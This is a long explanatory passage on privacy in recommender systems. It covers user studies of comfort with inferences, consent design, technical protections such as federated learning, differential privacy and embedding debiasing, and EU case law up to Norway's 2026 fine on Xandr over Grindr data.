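*I Know Even If You Don't Tell Me*, presented by Sumit Asthana and colleagues at the 2024 CHI conference, is the closest of these studies to a recommender. In two experiments, 877 people answered questions about themselves to get recommendations for public art. They then saw what an AI system had inferred from their answers, and chose whether it could use the inferences and the answers. Participants were more restrictive when an inference was sensitive or wrong. After seeing such an inference, they also became more restrictive about the answers that had led to it.

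Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, found something similar with much more intimate data. They paid 465 US adults $15 each to install an app that read their contacts, calendar, location and ten of their photos. Language models then made five inferences about each person. The models concluded that one user or someone close to them was LGBTQ+ because Grindr appeared in the contacts, and they took a calendar entry for an ultrasound as a sign of pregnancy. Participants rated 49% of the inferences as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate.

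Before and after using the app, participants said how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each kind of data. The table shows the chance that a typical participant would be somewhat or very comfortable, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
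| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

These changes are large but may overstate what people would do. The study had no comparison group, participants may have sensed that the researchers expected them to be concerned, and nobody checked which permissions they later granted. When asked directly, 52% said they would change their behaviour and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share.

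Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Pew found the same pattern in 2018, when 78% of the Facebook users who thought their list was inaccurate were uncomfortable with it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate. This may be partly because accurate inferences are often banal, such as the area someone lives in. When people disliked an accurate inference, they described the subject as sensitive or private in 65% of their explanations.

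A company therefore cannot reassure the people it mislabels by telling them that its guesses are unreliable.

### Who uses the inference

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their conversations. Each person rated about 12 inferences. Most reacted with curiosity, and the average comfort score was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable.

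Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising scored 1.7 for comfort, while those that were intrusive but unsurprising scored 3.2, so surprise accounted for much of the discomfort. Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

The largest differences depended on who would use the inference:

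- the AI platform, to improve conversations: 3.75
- advertisers, to target ads: 2.58
- outside tools that act for the user: 2.34

Participants saw the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with, and the others as outside that agreement. The eighteen participants, most of whom used AI every day, do not represent the public. Still, a drop of more than a point on a five-point scale suggests that they objected more to sharing than to inference. None of these experiments compared collection, inference and sharing directly, but in the first two experiments, people became less willing to allow collection once they saw what it made possible.

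The distinction these participants drew is less clear on Facebook and TikTok, which use their own profiles of users on advertisers' behalf. A user who trusts the platform but not advertisers could reasonably accept or reject that arrangement, and Monteiro and colleagues' question does not separate the two cases.

### Health, religion, location and emotion

In *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising*, Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US adults how comfortable they were with 28 advertising topics, including bicycles, gambling websites and treatment for eating disorders. Comfort varied gradually across the topics, with no clear point at which a topic became sensitive.

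They also asked about contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page someone is reading instead of to a profile. People were more comfortable with it on average, but not for some of the most sensitive topics, where they may object to seeing the ad at all, however the company chose it.

Relevance was associated with greater comfort for some topics and less for others. This is a problem for recommender systems, which try to maximise relevance. An ad for an eating disorder clinic is most relevant to someone with an eating disorder, who may also be the person most upset to see it.

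Evidence on the other categories is thinner. The permission ratings suggest that people are about as protective of their location as of their calendars, and less protective of it than of their contacts. For emotion, Nazanin Andalibi and Justin Buss interviewed 13 US social media users in 2020, many of whom found emotion recognition invasive and scary. Surveys rarely include a separate question about religion. *Beyond PII* found little difference in concern between the types of personal detail it tested, so ranking the four categories would be premature. On current evidence, who receives an inference seems to affect people's comfort at least as much as what the inference is about.

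### What people get in return

Many people value services that use sensitive data. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that a quarter use AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information finds it at least somewhat helpful, but they are split on whether they feel comfortable sharing health information with a chatbot.

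A feed can show people things they would not have known to search for. In interviews that Ellen Simpson and Bryan Semaan reported in 2021, LGBTQ+ TikTok users said their feeds had helped them explore and affirm their identities. Ashlee Milton and colleagues reported similar accounts in 2023 from people who had found information and a sense of community in TikTok's mental-health videos. A gay teenager in a hostile town might find LGBTQ+ videos this way without typing a search that a parent could discover. An outright ban on inferring sexual orientation could stop the feed from recommending them.

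Both groups of interviewees also described harm. Some LGBTQ+ users said the feed violated their identities as well as affirming them, and some of those watching mental-health videos struggled to stop the feed from showing them more. These interviews are good evidence that the benefits exist, but not of how common they are.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that users value personalised feeds. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and these users spent much less time on both platforms. But people may spend longer on a feed without being glad they did. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), Yang, Mousavi and colleagues classed 27% of 1,590 TikTok users as "highly likely addicted", based on the users' own answers about matters such as withdrawal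 and conflict.

### The privacy paradox

In the 2023 Pew survey, 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data. Yet many people who express concern accept tracking and leave their settings unchanged, a mismatch known as the privacy paradox. In one survey, only 7% of chatbot users had opted out of having their data used to train models.

In another experiment, researchers sent some participants an ad that used their personal details, without telling them it was part of the research. About half of them volunteered that they felt creeped out, angry or otherwise alarmed. They then disclosed as much personal information as people who had received a generic ad, and nearly everyone answered questions about their religion, finances and voting.

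One interpretation is that people's actions show what they want more reliably than their stated concerns about privacy do. Companies have an interest in this view, but it isn't absurd. Someone who knows that a video service studies their viewing, and likes the recommendations, may have decided that they are worth the loss of privacy.

The main reply is that a choice reveals a preference only if the person understands it and has a real alternative. The 74% of Facebook users who did not know about their interest lists could not have objected by editing them. TikTok's American users could reject its new terms in January 2026 only by giving up the app. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has also argued that people can care about privacy in general and share a particular fact with a particular recipient without contradicting themselves. The people alarmed by the ad did not suspect that the researchers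 had sent it, so they had no reason to trust the researchers less.

Participants in Radway and colleagues' experiment also appeared to contradict themselves. A typical participant was unlikely to be comfortable giving their contacts to a social media company, yet all 465 gave at least 30 contacts to the researchers' app. The researchers had promised to protect and delete the data, and roughly half of the eligible people they approached did not take part. The participants' willingness to share looks more like a judgement about the recipient than indifference to privacy.

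### How the choice is presented

The design of a consent screen affects what people choose, so their settings don't simply reveal fixed preferences. Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, tested this in a field experiment on cookie banners by hiding options behind extra clicks, changing their order or highlighting some of them in colour. Without such steering, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time, so many accept tracking even on a fair banner. Hiding an option behind extra clicks led many people to choose one that was easier to reach, so a high acceptance rate on an unfair banner is weak evidence of what they want.

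Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, using a prompt that makes both answers equally easy to select. Industry estimates of the share who agree range from about a quarter to about half, depending on which apps and users the firms count. Many people refuse when refusing takes one tap, although the word "track" in the prompt may also make them more likely to refuse.

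Most privacy controls take effort to use. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to find controls scattered across inconsistent interfaces. It adds that most controls offer only a yes or no, while people's preferences depend on context. Someone may want a feed to use their interest in running but not their searches about miscarriage, and few settings allow that.

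Large platforms in the EU must offer a feed that does not use profiling, but few public figures show how many people choose it. Low uptake would be hard to interpret anyway. In October 2025 a Dutch court criticised Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they chose the alternative.

The Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026) reports that 85% of 1,003 US adults said they recognised the blue triangle that marks targeted ads. The advertising industry commissioned the survey, and people can recognise the triangle without using it or knowing that it leads to an opt-out.

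Researchers can study records of what people do instead of relying on what they say, but this introduces another bias. Yang and colleagues offered all 1,590 of their survey participants between $5 and $16 to donate their TikTok data. Only 187 took part in that stage, and 107 donations were usable. The people who care most about privacy are probably among those who did not take part, so donated data may make users look less concerned about privacy than they are. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) notes that interviews and surveys, for their part, often do not show what people would actually decide.

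Choice experiments come closer to a real decision than surveys do. In one, participants chose between a standard basket of products and one personalised by an AI system. Personalisation required sharing data that might leak to a pricing algorithm. About half chose the personalised basket when they knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, as many as when the leak posed no threat. Significantly fewer did when they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Some people will therefore accept a privacy risk if they know its probability, but users of Facebook or TikTok almost never learn that probability.

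## Technical protections and how they perform in tests

Engineers can calculate a limit on the risk to each user for some technical protections, but researchers can test most others only by attacking the protected system and measuring how much less they learn than they would without the protection. Protections can act on the user's phone, on stored histories, during training, on the recommendations or after a user asks for deletion. In general, the earlier a protection acts, the fewer organisations hold the original data.

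### Ranking on the user's own device

A company can rank items for a user without having that user's history on its servers. The invented video service could send its four video embeddings to Dev's phone. The phone would record that Dev watched the meatless suppers, calculate the embedding (0.4, −0.15) and put the choir first, without sending any of this to the company. *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (2018) describes a protocol of this kind, which lets a new user learn her own embedding and predict her ratings while preserving her privacy.

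The download is manageable for a shop but not for YouTube. At four bytes per number, 20 numbers for each of the 199,000 Amazon fashion products take up about 16 megabytes, while a billion videos would need 80 gigabytes. A service that large would have to pick candidates on its own servers, which would require some information about what Dev likes. Each video that Dev's phone fetched would also reveal something about Dev to the service.

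Someone still has to train the item embeddings, which takes data from many users. Federated learning does this without collecting their histories:

1. The company sends the current model to users' phones.
2. Each phone adjusts its copy of the model to fit the history stored on that phone.
3. The phone sends back the adjustment but not the history.
4. The company averages the adjustments into a new model.

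The adjustments can still give the history away. In a simple recommender, a phone's adjustment to one video's embedding is:

change = step size × error × user's embedding

The error is the gap between the user's response and the predicted score. A completed viewing counts as 1 and Dev's predicted score for the meatless suppers is 0.365, so the error is 0.635. With a step size of 0.1, the phone sends (0.0254, −0.0095) for that video. In the simplest design it sends nothing for videos Dev has not watched, so the company can see what Dev watched. The two numbers are also proportional to Dev's embedding, so the company can use them to rank every other video for Dev, which puts the choir first.

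Phones can hide their individual adjustments to the model by adding noise, or by encrypting them so that the company can read only the total. *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (Jha and Gummadilli, 2026) combines federated learning with noise for online shops. But *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) points out that federated learning does not protect the finished model, so an outsider may still be able to use the model's answers to work out whose data trained it. An abusive partner who can unlock the phone may also find the user's history there.

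### Differential privacy

Random noise can come with a guarantee. Suppose an app asks its users whether they have an illness that affects 2% of people. Each phone reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This method is called randomised response. If Ana's phone reports "yes", the chance that she has the illness is:

(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25) = 0.015 / 0.26 ≈ 6%

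An insurer who saw Ana's "yes" would learn little, because nearly all the people whose phones report "yes" are healthy. The company can still estimate how common the illness is. The expected share of "yes" reports is 25% plus half the true share, so if 26% of reports are "yes", the estimated true share is 2%. With a million users, this estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.1 percentage points. With a thousand users, the typical error would be nearly 3 points, more than the 2% being measured. Large companies can therefore use much stronger protection of this kind than small ones and still get a useful estimate.

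Differential privacy extends the idea to any calculation. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outputs O:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, δ (delta). The factor is e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Engineers commonly set δ to one divided by the number of records. In a randomised-response survey about an illness, where a "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has the illness as from someone who doesn't, e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

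Privacy budgets add up when a system uses the same data repeatedly. If Ana's phone made a fresh random choice each time the app asked, five "yes" reports in a row would raise the estimated chance that she is ill from 2% to 83%. A guarantee for one record may also protect a person only weakly, because a viewing history can contain thousands of records.

Differential privacy is a strong defence against membership inference but a weak one against attribute inference, because it does not hide patterns that many people share. The link between meatless suppers and gospel choirs comes from a large number of churchgoers, so it would survive the added noise, and anyone who saw Dev's viewing history could still guess at Dev's religion.

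### Disguising the stored history

Obfuscation changes a user's record to make a particular trait harder to infer. In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed that a recommender could accurately infer people's gender from their film ratings, as long as a relatively small number of other users had disclosed theirs. They then hid users' gender by adding ratings to each record, with an insignificant effect on the recommendations.

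BlurMe adds films that are typical of the other gender. In an example from Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021), in *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, a man's history might gain "Gone with the Wind". But if every man's history contains that film, the disguise is obvious, and some men would not want it there. Slokom and colleagues therefore developed PerBlur, which chooses films to suit each user:

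1. A classifier finds the 50 films that most strongly suggest each gender.
2. From the other gender's list, the program picks films that people with similar tastes to the user have rated.
3. It adds these films, with predicted ratings, until the history is longer by a set percentage.
4. It stops using a film once that film appears twice as often as in the original data.

The program can also remove the films most typical of the user's own gender. The table gives results for the MovieLens film ratings. Ranking quality is higher when films that users chose appear nearer the top of their lists.

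| Stored data | AUC for gender | Ranking quality (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.163 |
| BlurMe, 5% more ratings | 0.48 | 0.154 |
| PerBlur, 5% more ratings | 0.59 | 0.164 |

PerBlur left the recommendations almost unchanged but did not hide gender completely. Adding 2% more ratings and removing films typical of the user's gender lowered the AUC for predicting gender to 0.53. Women already had worse recommendations than men. Adding 5% more ratings slightly lowered ranking quality for women, from 0.148 to 0.144, and slightly raised it for men, a difference that the overall ranking score does not show.

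More disguise can give less protection. With 10% added and typical films removed, the AUC fell to 0.14, meaning the classifier was wrong most of the time. An attacker who noticed this could reverse every guess and reach an AUC of 0.86, almost as good as with the original data.

The tests assume an attacker who trained a classifier on undisguised histories. Someone with a few hundred disguised histories and those users' genders could probably train a better one. Slokom and colleagues designed PerBlur for data breaches and for "mission creep", where a company or its new owner starts using old data for a new purpose. It can protect users in those cases only if the company has deleted the original histories. PerBlur also has to know each user's gender before it can disguise it.

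### Noise during training

The Netflix Prize data became an early test of differential privacy in recommenders. In 2009, a year after Narayanan and Shmatikov published their attack on those data, Mironov and McSherry adapted the contest's leading methods in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*. They added noise to the totals used to learn which films go together, then combined the results with each user's own ratings. The private versions still outperformed Netflix's own system of the time. This design would keep one user's ratings from being revealed by another's recommendations, but Netflix would still hold both users' ratings.

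Many newer systems add the noise at each step of training, after limiting how much any one record can change the model. Others add it before the data leave the user, as in randomised response. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy–Utility–Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested both approaches on four recommenders. Strict privacy budgets clearly reduced ranking quality, most of all when noise was added during training. Quality fell most for users with niche tastes.

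That result makes sense because noise that hides one person among a blockbuster's 100,000 viewers barely affects the total, but the same noise can overwhelm the 50 ratings of an obscure documentary. The Netflix attack identified people most easily through obscure films, so the users who most need the protection also lose the most accuracy in their recommendations.

Some recent results look much better. *DPSR* (2025) reports a typical error of 0.98 rating points with ε at 1, compared with 1.10 for an ordinary recommender without privacy protection. Noise does not improve recommendations, so the gain must come from the steps DPSR uses to clean the data after adding noise. Those steps might also help the ordinary recommender, so a comparison in which both use them would better show how much the privacy protection reduces accuracy.

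Another way to preserve accuracy is to add less noise. *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy to Improve the Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Recommendations* (2026) identifies the ratings in each history that most strongly suggest a sensitive trait. It replaces some of these with random ratings of random items and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. For Dev, the system might replace the meatless suppers and keep a dozen football videos. The formal guarantee then covers only part of the history, and someone has to decide in advance which trait to hide.

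### Removing a trait from embeddings

A company can also train a recommender so that its embeddings no longer reveal a chosen trait. One method is adversarial training, which Escobedo and colleagues used to hide gender. A classifier repeatedly predicts the trait from the embeddings, and training changes the embeddings to make the classifier fail. Adversarial training can be unstable, so Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tried a method without an opposing classifier.

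RAID first trains an ordinary recommender for a few rounds. It then sorts users by the trait, for example into men and women, and treats each group's embeddings as a cloud of points. It calculates a central cloud between the groups and continues training to minimise:

recommendation error + η × sum of squared distances from each group's cloud to the central cloud

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other. The weight η (eta) sets the importance of hiding the trait relative to accuracy. Once the clouds coincide, an embedding no longer shows which group a user belongs to. RAID also keeps the central cloud from becoming too compact, because squeezing all users together would remove information about their tastes as well as their gender.

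The table compares five versions of one recommender trained on the MovieLens data. The middle column gives the classifier's balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of users whose top ten recommendations included a film that they had chosen and the researchers had held back.

| Protection | Accuracy in guessing gender | Held-back film in top ten |
|---|---|---|
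| None | 75% | 10.6% |
| Noise added to finished embeddings | 73% | 1.5% |
| Adjusting embeddings after training | 50% | 8.0% |
| Adversarial training | 52% | 9.8% |
| RAID | 50% | 9.8% |

Across four datasets and three types of recommender, RAID reduced recommendation quality by about 6% on average, and noise reduced it by about 59%. The noise result is weak evidence against differential privacy in general, because differential privacy limits what a system reveals about single records and is not designed to hide gender.

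RAID did not always succeed. With one recommender trained on Last.fm data, the classifier still guessed gender with 64% accuracy, down from 73%. Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees the embeddings but not the histories behind them. The company has those histories, so it could train a classifier on them instead.

To hide users' religion in this way, a company would first have to know the religion of at least some of them, much as auditors need data on race to measure discrimination. The RAID experiments did not test religion or health, which may be harder to remove without making the recommendations worse. If RAID shifted the points representing churchgoers to overlap with everyone else's, the gospel choir would probably rank lower for the people who most want to see it.

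### Randomising the recommendations

A list of recommendations can reveal a user's tastes to someone looking over their shoulder, even if the company keeps everything else secret. Xingyu Fu of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and colleagues studied how a shop could make such a list less revealing. Under the best policy in their model, the shop gives every product above a certain place in the customer's ranking the same high chance of appearing and every other product the same low chance, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI recommendations can balance privacy with accuracy*.

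An invented shop has ten products and recommends one at a time. It makes each of Ben's three favourites three times as likely to appear as each of the others, so each favourite has a 19% chance and each other product about 6%. An observer who has seen no recommendations would give any product a 30% chance of being one of Ben's favourites. Seeing it recommended raises that to 56%, so the observer learns something but can't be sure. The privacy budget is ln 3, as in randomised response.

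With this protection, Ben sees a product outside his top three 44% of the time. With a thousand products and the same threshold, he would see a favourite less than 1% of the time, so a large shop would have to lower the threshold or accept weaker privacy. Repeated recommendations also use up the privacy budget, and Fu warns that over time they can reveal a customer's complete ranking.

Less accurate recommendations may benefit customers by lowering prices. Sellers can charge more if they know that a shop shows their product only to people who love it. *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommender Systems*, the paper behind the UNSW article, finds that when retailers set their own prices, more privacy can leave customers better or worse off, because they get worse matches but may pay less. When prices are fixed, customers get worse matches without lower prices. These results come from an economic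 model, and nobody has tested them on real shoppers.

The UNSW article gives two real examples of added randomness: the unrelated products in Target's baby mailings, and TikTok's promise to add "disruptive" content to its feeds so that outsiders can't fully work out users' preferences. It gives no privacy budget for either company, so readers can't tell how much protection the added items provide. Target's additions did not limit what Target itself knew.

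### Deleting data after training

European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a stored record does not change a model that has already learned from it. The surest solution is to retrain the model without the record, which takes a lot of computation if requests arrive every day. A faster way is to train several smaller models on separate parts of the data and retrain only the one that used the deleted record. Engineers call such methods machine unlearning.

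He and colleagues developed RecPS to help users decide what to delete. It gives each interaction, such as a purchase or a rating, a privacy score that reflects how easily an attacker could tell that the model trained on it. To calculate the scores, they trained about 500 models, each on a random half of the interactions. About 250 of these models had therefore seen any given purchase and about 250 had not. They then ran a membership inference attack on all of them:

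score = ln(share flagged among models that saw the purchase / share flagged among models that did not)

If the attack flags 60% of the models trained on Ana's purchase and 1% of those trained without it, the score is ln 60, or 4.1. The score can be compared with ε, because differential privacy limits the same ratio. Users' average scores in the experiments ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, or ratios of about 58 to 144. Randomised response as described above limits the ratio to 3.

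These scores probably overstate the everyday risk. Once the results are known, RecPS chooses the cut-off that most favours the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker can see the exact probability the model gives each item, which shops rarely show. The approach is deliberately cautious because a model's owner would want to know the worst case.

The scores could help limit how much deletion harms recommendations. In one test on Amazon music data, the researchers deleted everything from the 5% of users with the highest scores, and the recommender's hit rate fell by 37%. When they deleted only the riskiest 70% of those users' interactions, all of these users dropped below the original cut-off for the top 5%, and the hit rate fell by 16%. Selective deletion helped a different type of recommender much less, reducing the loss only from 11% to 10%. Deleting the top 5% of users also changed the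 remaining users' scores, and 10% to 20% of them became slightly easier to detect.

A high score means an interaction is easy to detect, not that it is embarrassing. An obscure jazz album could easily score higher than a guide to living with bipolar disorder, so users would still have to decide which purchases to hide.

Unlearning also leaves the patterns from other people's data in place. If the video service removed every trace of Dev's history, its embeddings would still link meatless cooking to gospel choirs. If Dev then watched one more cooking video, the choir would return to the top of the page. Retraining the service's model does not affect any copies of the data that advertisers or brokers already hold.

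### When the platform is the adversary

The main objection to these protections is that most guard against outsiders or hide one specific trait, while the platform still learns what it needs. Neither PerBlur nor RAID helps users who are mainly worried about the company itself, because a company that uses PerBlur has to know their genders and one that uses RAID keeps their full histories.

In *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013), the attacker is the recommender itself. Services often learn new users' tastes by asking them to rate a few items. Bhagat and colleagues showed that a recommender could choose those items so that the ratings also revealed a trait the user had declined to disclose. The user would have no obvious way to tell that the items had been chosen for this purpose.

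A platform may not need most of the data it collects. In *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* (2014), Xin and Jaakkola divided users into a small public group, who share their preferences openly, and a large private group. They found that a moderate number of public users was enough for reasonably accurate recommendations. This strongly supports data minimisation, the practice of collecting only what a service needs. But people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. If few people with bipolar disorder shared their viewing, the service would learn little about what others with the condition find useful.

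Local processing can keep even the remaining data from the platform. *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (Hua, Xia and Zhong, 2015) presents a recommender that separates the calculations on private data from those the company performs, so that an untrusted company cannot learn anyone's ratings or embedding. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) presents a protocol that would let people get personalised predictions while hiding a trait, such as their politics, from the service.

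These designs show that how much a platform knows about its users is partly a choice rather than a technical requirement, at least for predicting ratings. They are harder to use in a business that sells advertising, because advertisers want to know who responded to their ads.

Local processing also limits only who knows about a user, not how the feed treats them. If Eli's phone did all the ranking, it would still show "My panic attacks" after "Why I feel hopeless". No company would know Eli had watched either video, but the feed could harm Eli just as much.

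### What companies use

He and colleagues write that successful deployments of these techniques have been limited, and that practitioners do not readily accept differential privacy because it makes models less accurate. Most rely on controlled access, in which a company stores the original data and decides which staff may use them. This does not reduce accuracy, but it fails if a trusted employee misuses the data or someone breaks in.

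There are some exceptions. UNSW BusinessThink reports that companies such as Google and Apple already use federated learning to keep data on people's devices, though it does not name a recommender that works this way. Meta adds noise when it measures who sees housing ads, but that noise does not protect the viewing histories and clicks that Meta uses to rank posts and ads.

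## European rules and how they have been applied

Most companies control access to their users' data, so any firm limit on what a platform does with sensitive data has to come from law. In the EU, the GDPR governs the data, the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs feeds and advertisements on online platforms, and the AI Act governs some software that infers emotions or personal traits.

### A ban with exceptions

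Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data, and "processing" covers nearly anything a company can do with data, including collecting and sorting it. The article has ten exceptions, most for bodies such as employers, hospitals, courts and researchers. A commercial recommender can realistically rely on only two, which apply when the user has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the information.

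A company can often process ordinary personal data without asking the user, if it needs the data to fulfil a contract or has a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Article 9 has no equivalent exceptions, so if a viewing history counts as special category data, the video service has to ask.

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Explicit consent also requires a clear statement, such as ticking an empty box beside a sentence about using religious data for recommendations. A company that breaks Article 9 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

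### How the Court of Justice brought in inferences

Article 9 covers data "revealing" religion and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has read both words broadly in four judgments since 2022.

*OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including details about a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published many of these details online. One director, whom the court calls OT, had not filed a declaration and challenged the commission's decision against him. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but a man who named his husband would disclose it. The court held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

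For recommenders, this means that inferences can count as sensitive data, as well as statements. The judgment gives less guidance about weak inferences, such as one drawn from a single video about meatless suppers, because the inference from a husband's name is almost certain.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), from July 2023, was about tracking. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining people's accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent. Meta fought the order. The court held that if someone uses a site connected with a protected category, such as a gay dating site, Meta may be processing special category data just by linking that activity to the person's account. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data actually revealed such traits, but it settled several general points:

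- It does not matter whether the information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
- If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk without separating them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban.
- Visiting a page does not make the visit public. Pressing "Like" does so only if the user has chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people.
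- Meta could not justify personalised advertising by its own commercial interests. Users must be able to refuse and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

The first point defeats Facebook's reply that an interest is not a trait, at least as a defence under Article 9. It also weakens the position in the EDPB's 2020 draft, which allowed a company to hold revealing data as long as it drew no inference from them. The point about bulk collection could be even more disruptive, because if regulators enforced it literally, hardly any video service could keep a long viewing history without explicit consent.

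In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook had shown him ads aimed at gay people and invitations to matching events, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. According to the Austrian courts, Meta had relied on an analysis of interests, not directly on anyone's orientation. It had also shown him an ad for a politician because he had something in common with people who "liked" that politician, which is effectively collaborative filtering.

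Schrems mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion in 2019. In October 2024 the court held that this remark did not allow Meta to collect other data about his sexual orientation from outside apps and websites for advertising. It also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without any limit on time or type of data.

The limit on time could affect recommenders more than the ruling on the panel discussion does, because YouTube's files go back to the day a user joined. The court did not specify a maximum period. Its ruling concerned ads, but the principle it applied, that a company should use only the data it needs, also covers feeds.

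On the same day, the court decided *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the case of the four whose facts are closest to ordinary online shopping. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The court held that the customers' names, addresses and the medicines they ordered were health data. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, even though people sometimes buy medicine for a relative. The court also allowed EU countries to let competitors bring such cases, so a company can be sued there even if an overworked regulator takes no action.

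The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite. He thought that an order for non-prescription medicine supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about someone's health. Most of the inferences a recommender makes could be described the same way, and the court did not set a minimum probability. If the ruling covers hay-fever tablets, it is hard to see how it could exclude the box for used needles, a strong clue to diabetes, in Berke and colleagues' Amazon experiment.

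None of these judgments concerned an embedding. The court asks what the data make it possible to reveal, and a platform can train a model to read an embedding whenever it likes. This weakens any argument that the numbers reveal nothing until such a model exists. Dev's two numbers might still fall outside Article 9 because they come from a single cooking video, but it would be much harder to argue the same for an embedding built from ten years of viewing.

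### Grindr and Xandr

Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. On January 14, 2020, the Norwegian Consumer Council filed complaints with the country's data protection authority against Grindr and five advertising companies that received data through its app, according to noyb (2021), the privacy group Schrems founded, which worked on the complaints. One of the five, AppNexus, became Xandr and now belongs to Microsoft.

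In real-time bidding, Xandr's supply-side platform offered ad space in apps for sale, and its demand-side platform bought such space for advertisers. According to Rijo's account of the 54-page decision in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (2026), the technical evidence came from a traffic test by the security firm mnemonic, which examined the data flows between July and December 2019.

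The regulator found that Xandr had processed at least three facts about people: their advertising identifier, their IP address and their use of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. None of these directly states a person's sexual orientation, but the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) explains that the regulator treated using Grindr as data concerning sexual orientation. After *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it makes no difference that some users may have been straight.

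Xandr therefore needed explicit consent. It relied on the consent that Grindr had collected instead of asking users itself, and that consent was invalid. Until April 2020, people who wanted to use Grindr had to accept a privacy policy that included sharing their data. The regulator had fined Grindr NOK 65 million over this in December 2021, and Digital Policy Alert records that an appeal court upheld the fine in October 2025. PPC Land quotes the court's finding that "there was no real freedom of choice". The policy was also seven and a half pages long, and later became longer.

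Xandr replied that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that getting consent was Grindr's job. This was a serious defence, because Xandr never dealt with the users and could not show them a consent screen. Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council counted the same fact against Xandr, saying in Kaldestad (2026), *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros*, that none of Grindr's users would have known Xandr existed, let alone understood what it did with their data.

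The regulator sided with Myrstad. It found that Xandr was a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the processing, because it had made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. Each joint controller has to check for itself that the consent is valid. That is a heavy duty for a company dealing with thousands of apps, but Xandr could at least have refused requests from apps whose names alone reveal a protected trait.

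On October 2, 2026, the regulator fined Xandr NOK 92 million, about €8.5 million. It based the amount on Xandr's turnover, not Microsoft's. It also found that Xandr had deleted records about its use of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation, so it may never be known exactly where the data went.

Norway's regulator issued its decision on Xandr 2,453 days after the complaint, when the conduct it was punishing was more than six years old. Rijo (2026), in *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine*, found three gaps totalling 1,702 days in which the decision lists no correspondence with Xandr. The regulator may have been working on the case during those gaps, but it lowered the fine because of the delay.

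Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (Chen, 2026). Neither Xandr nor the appeals board appears to have announced an appeal.

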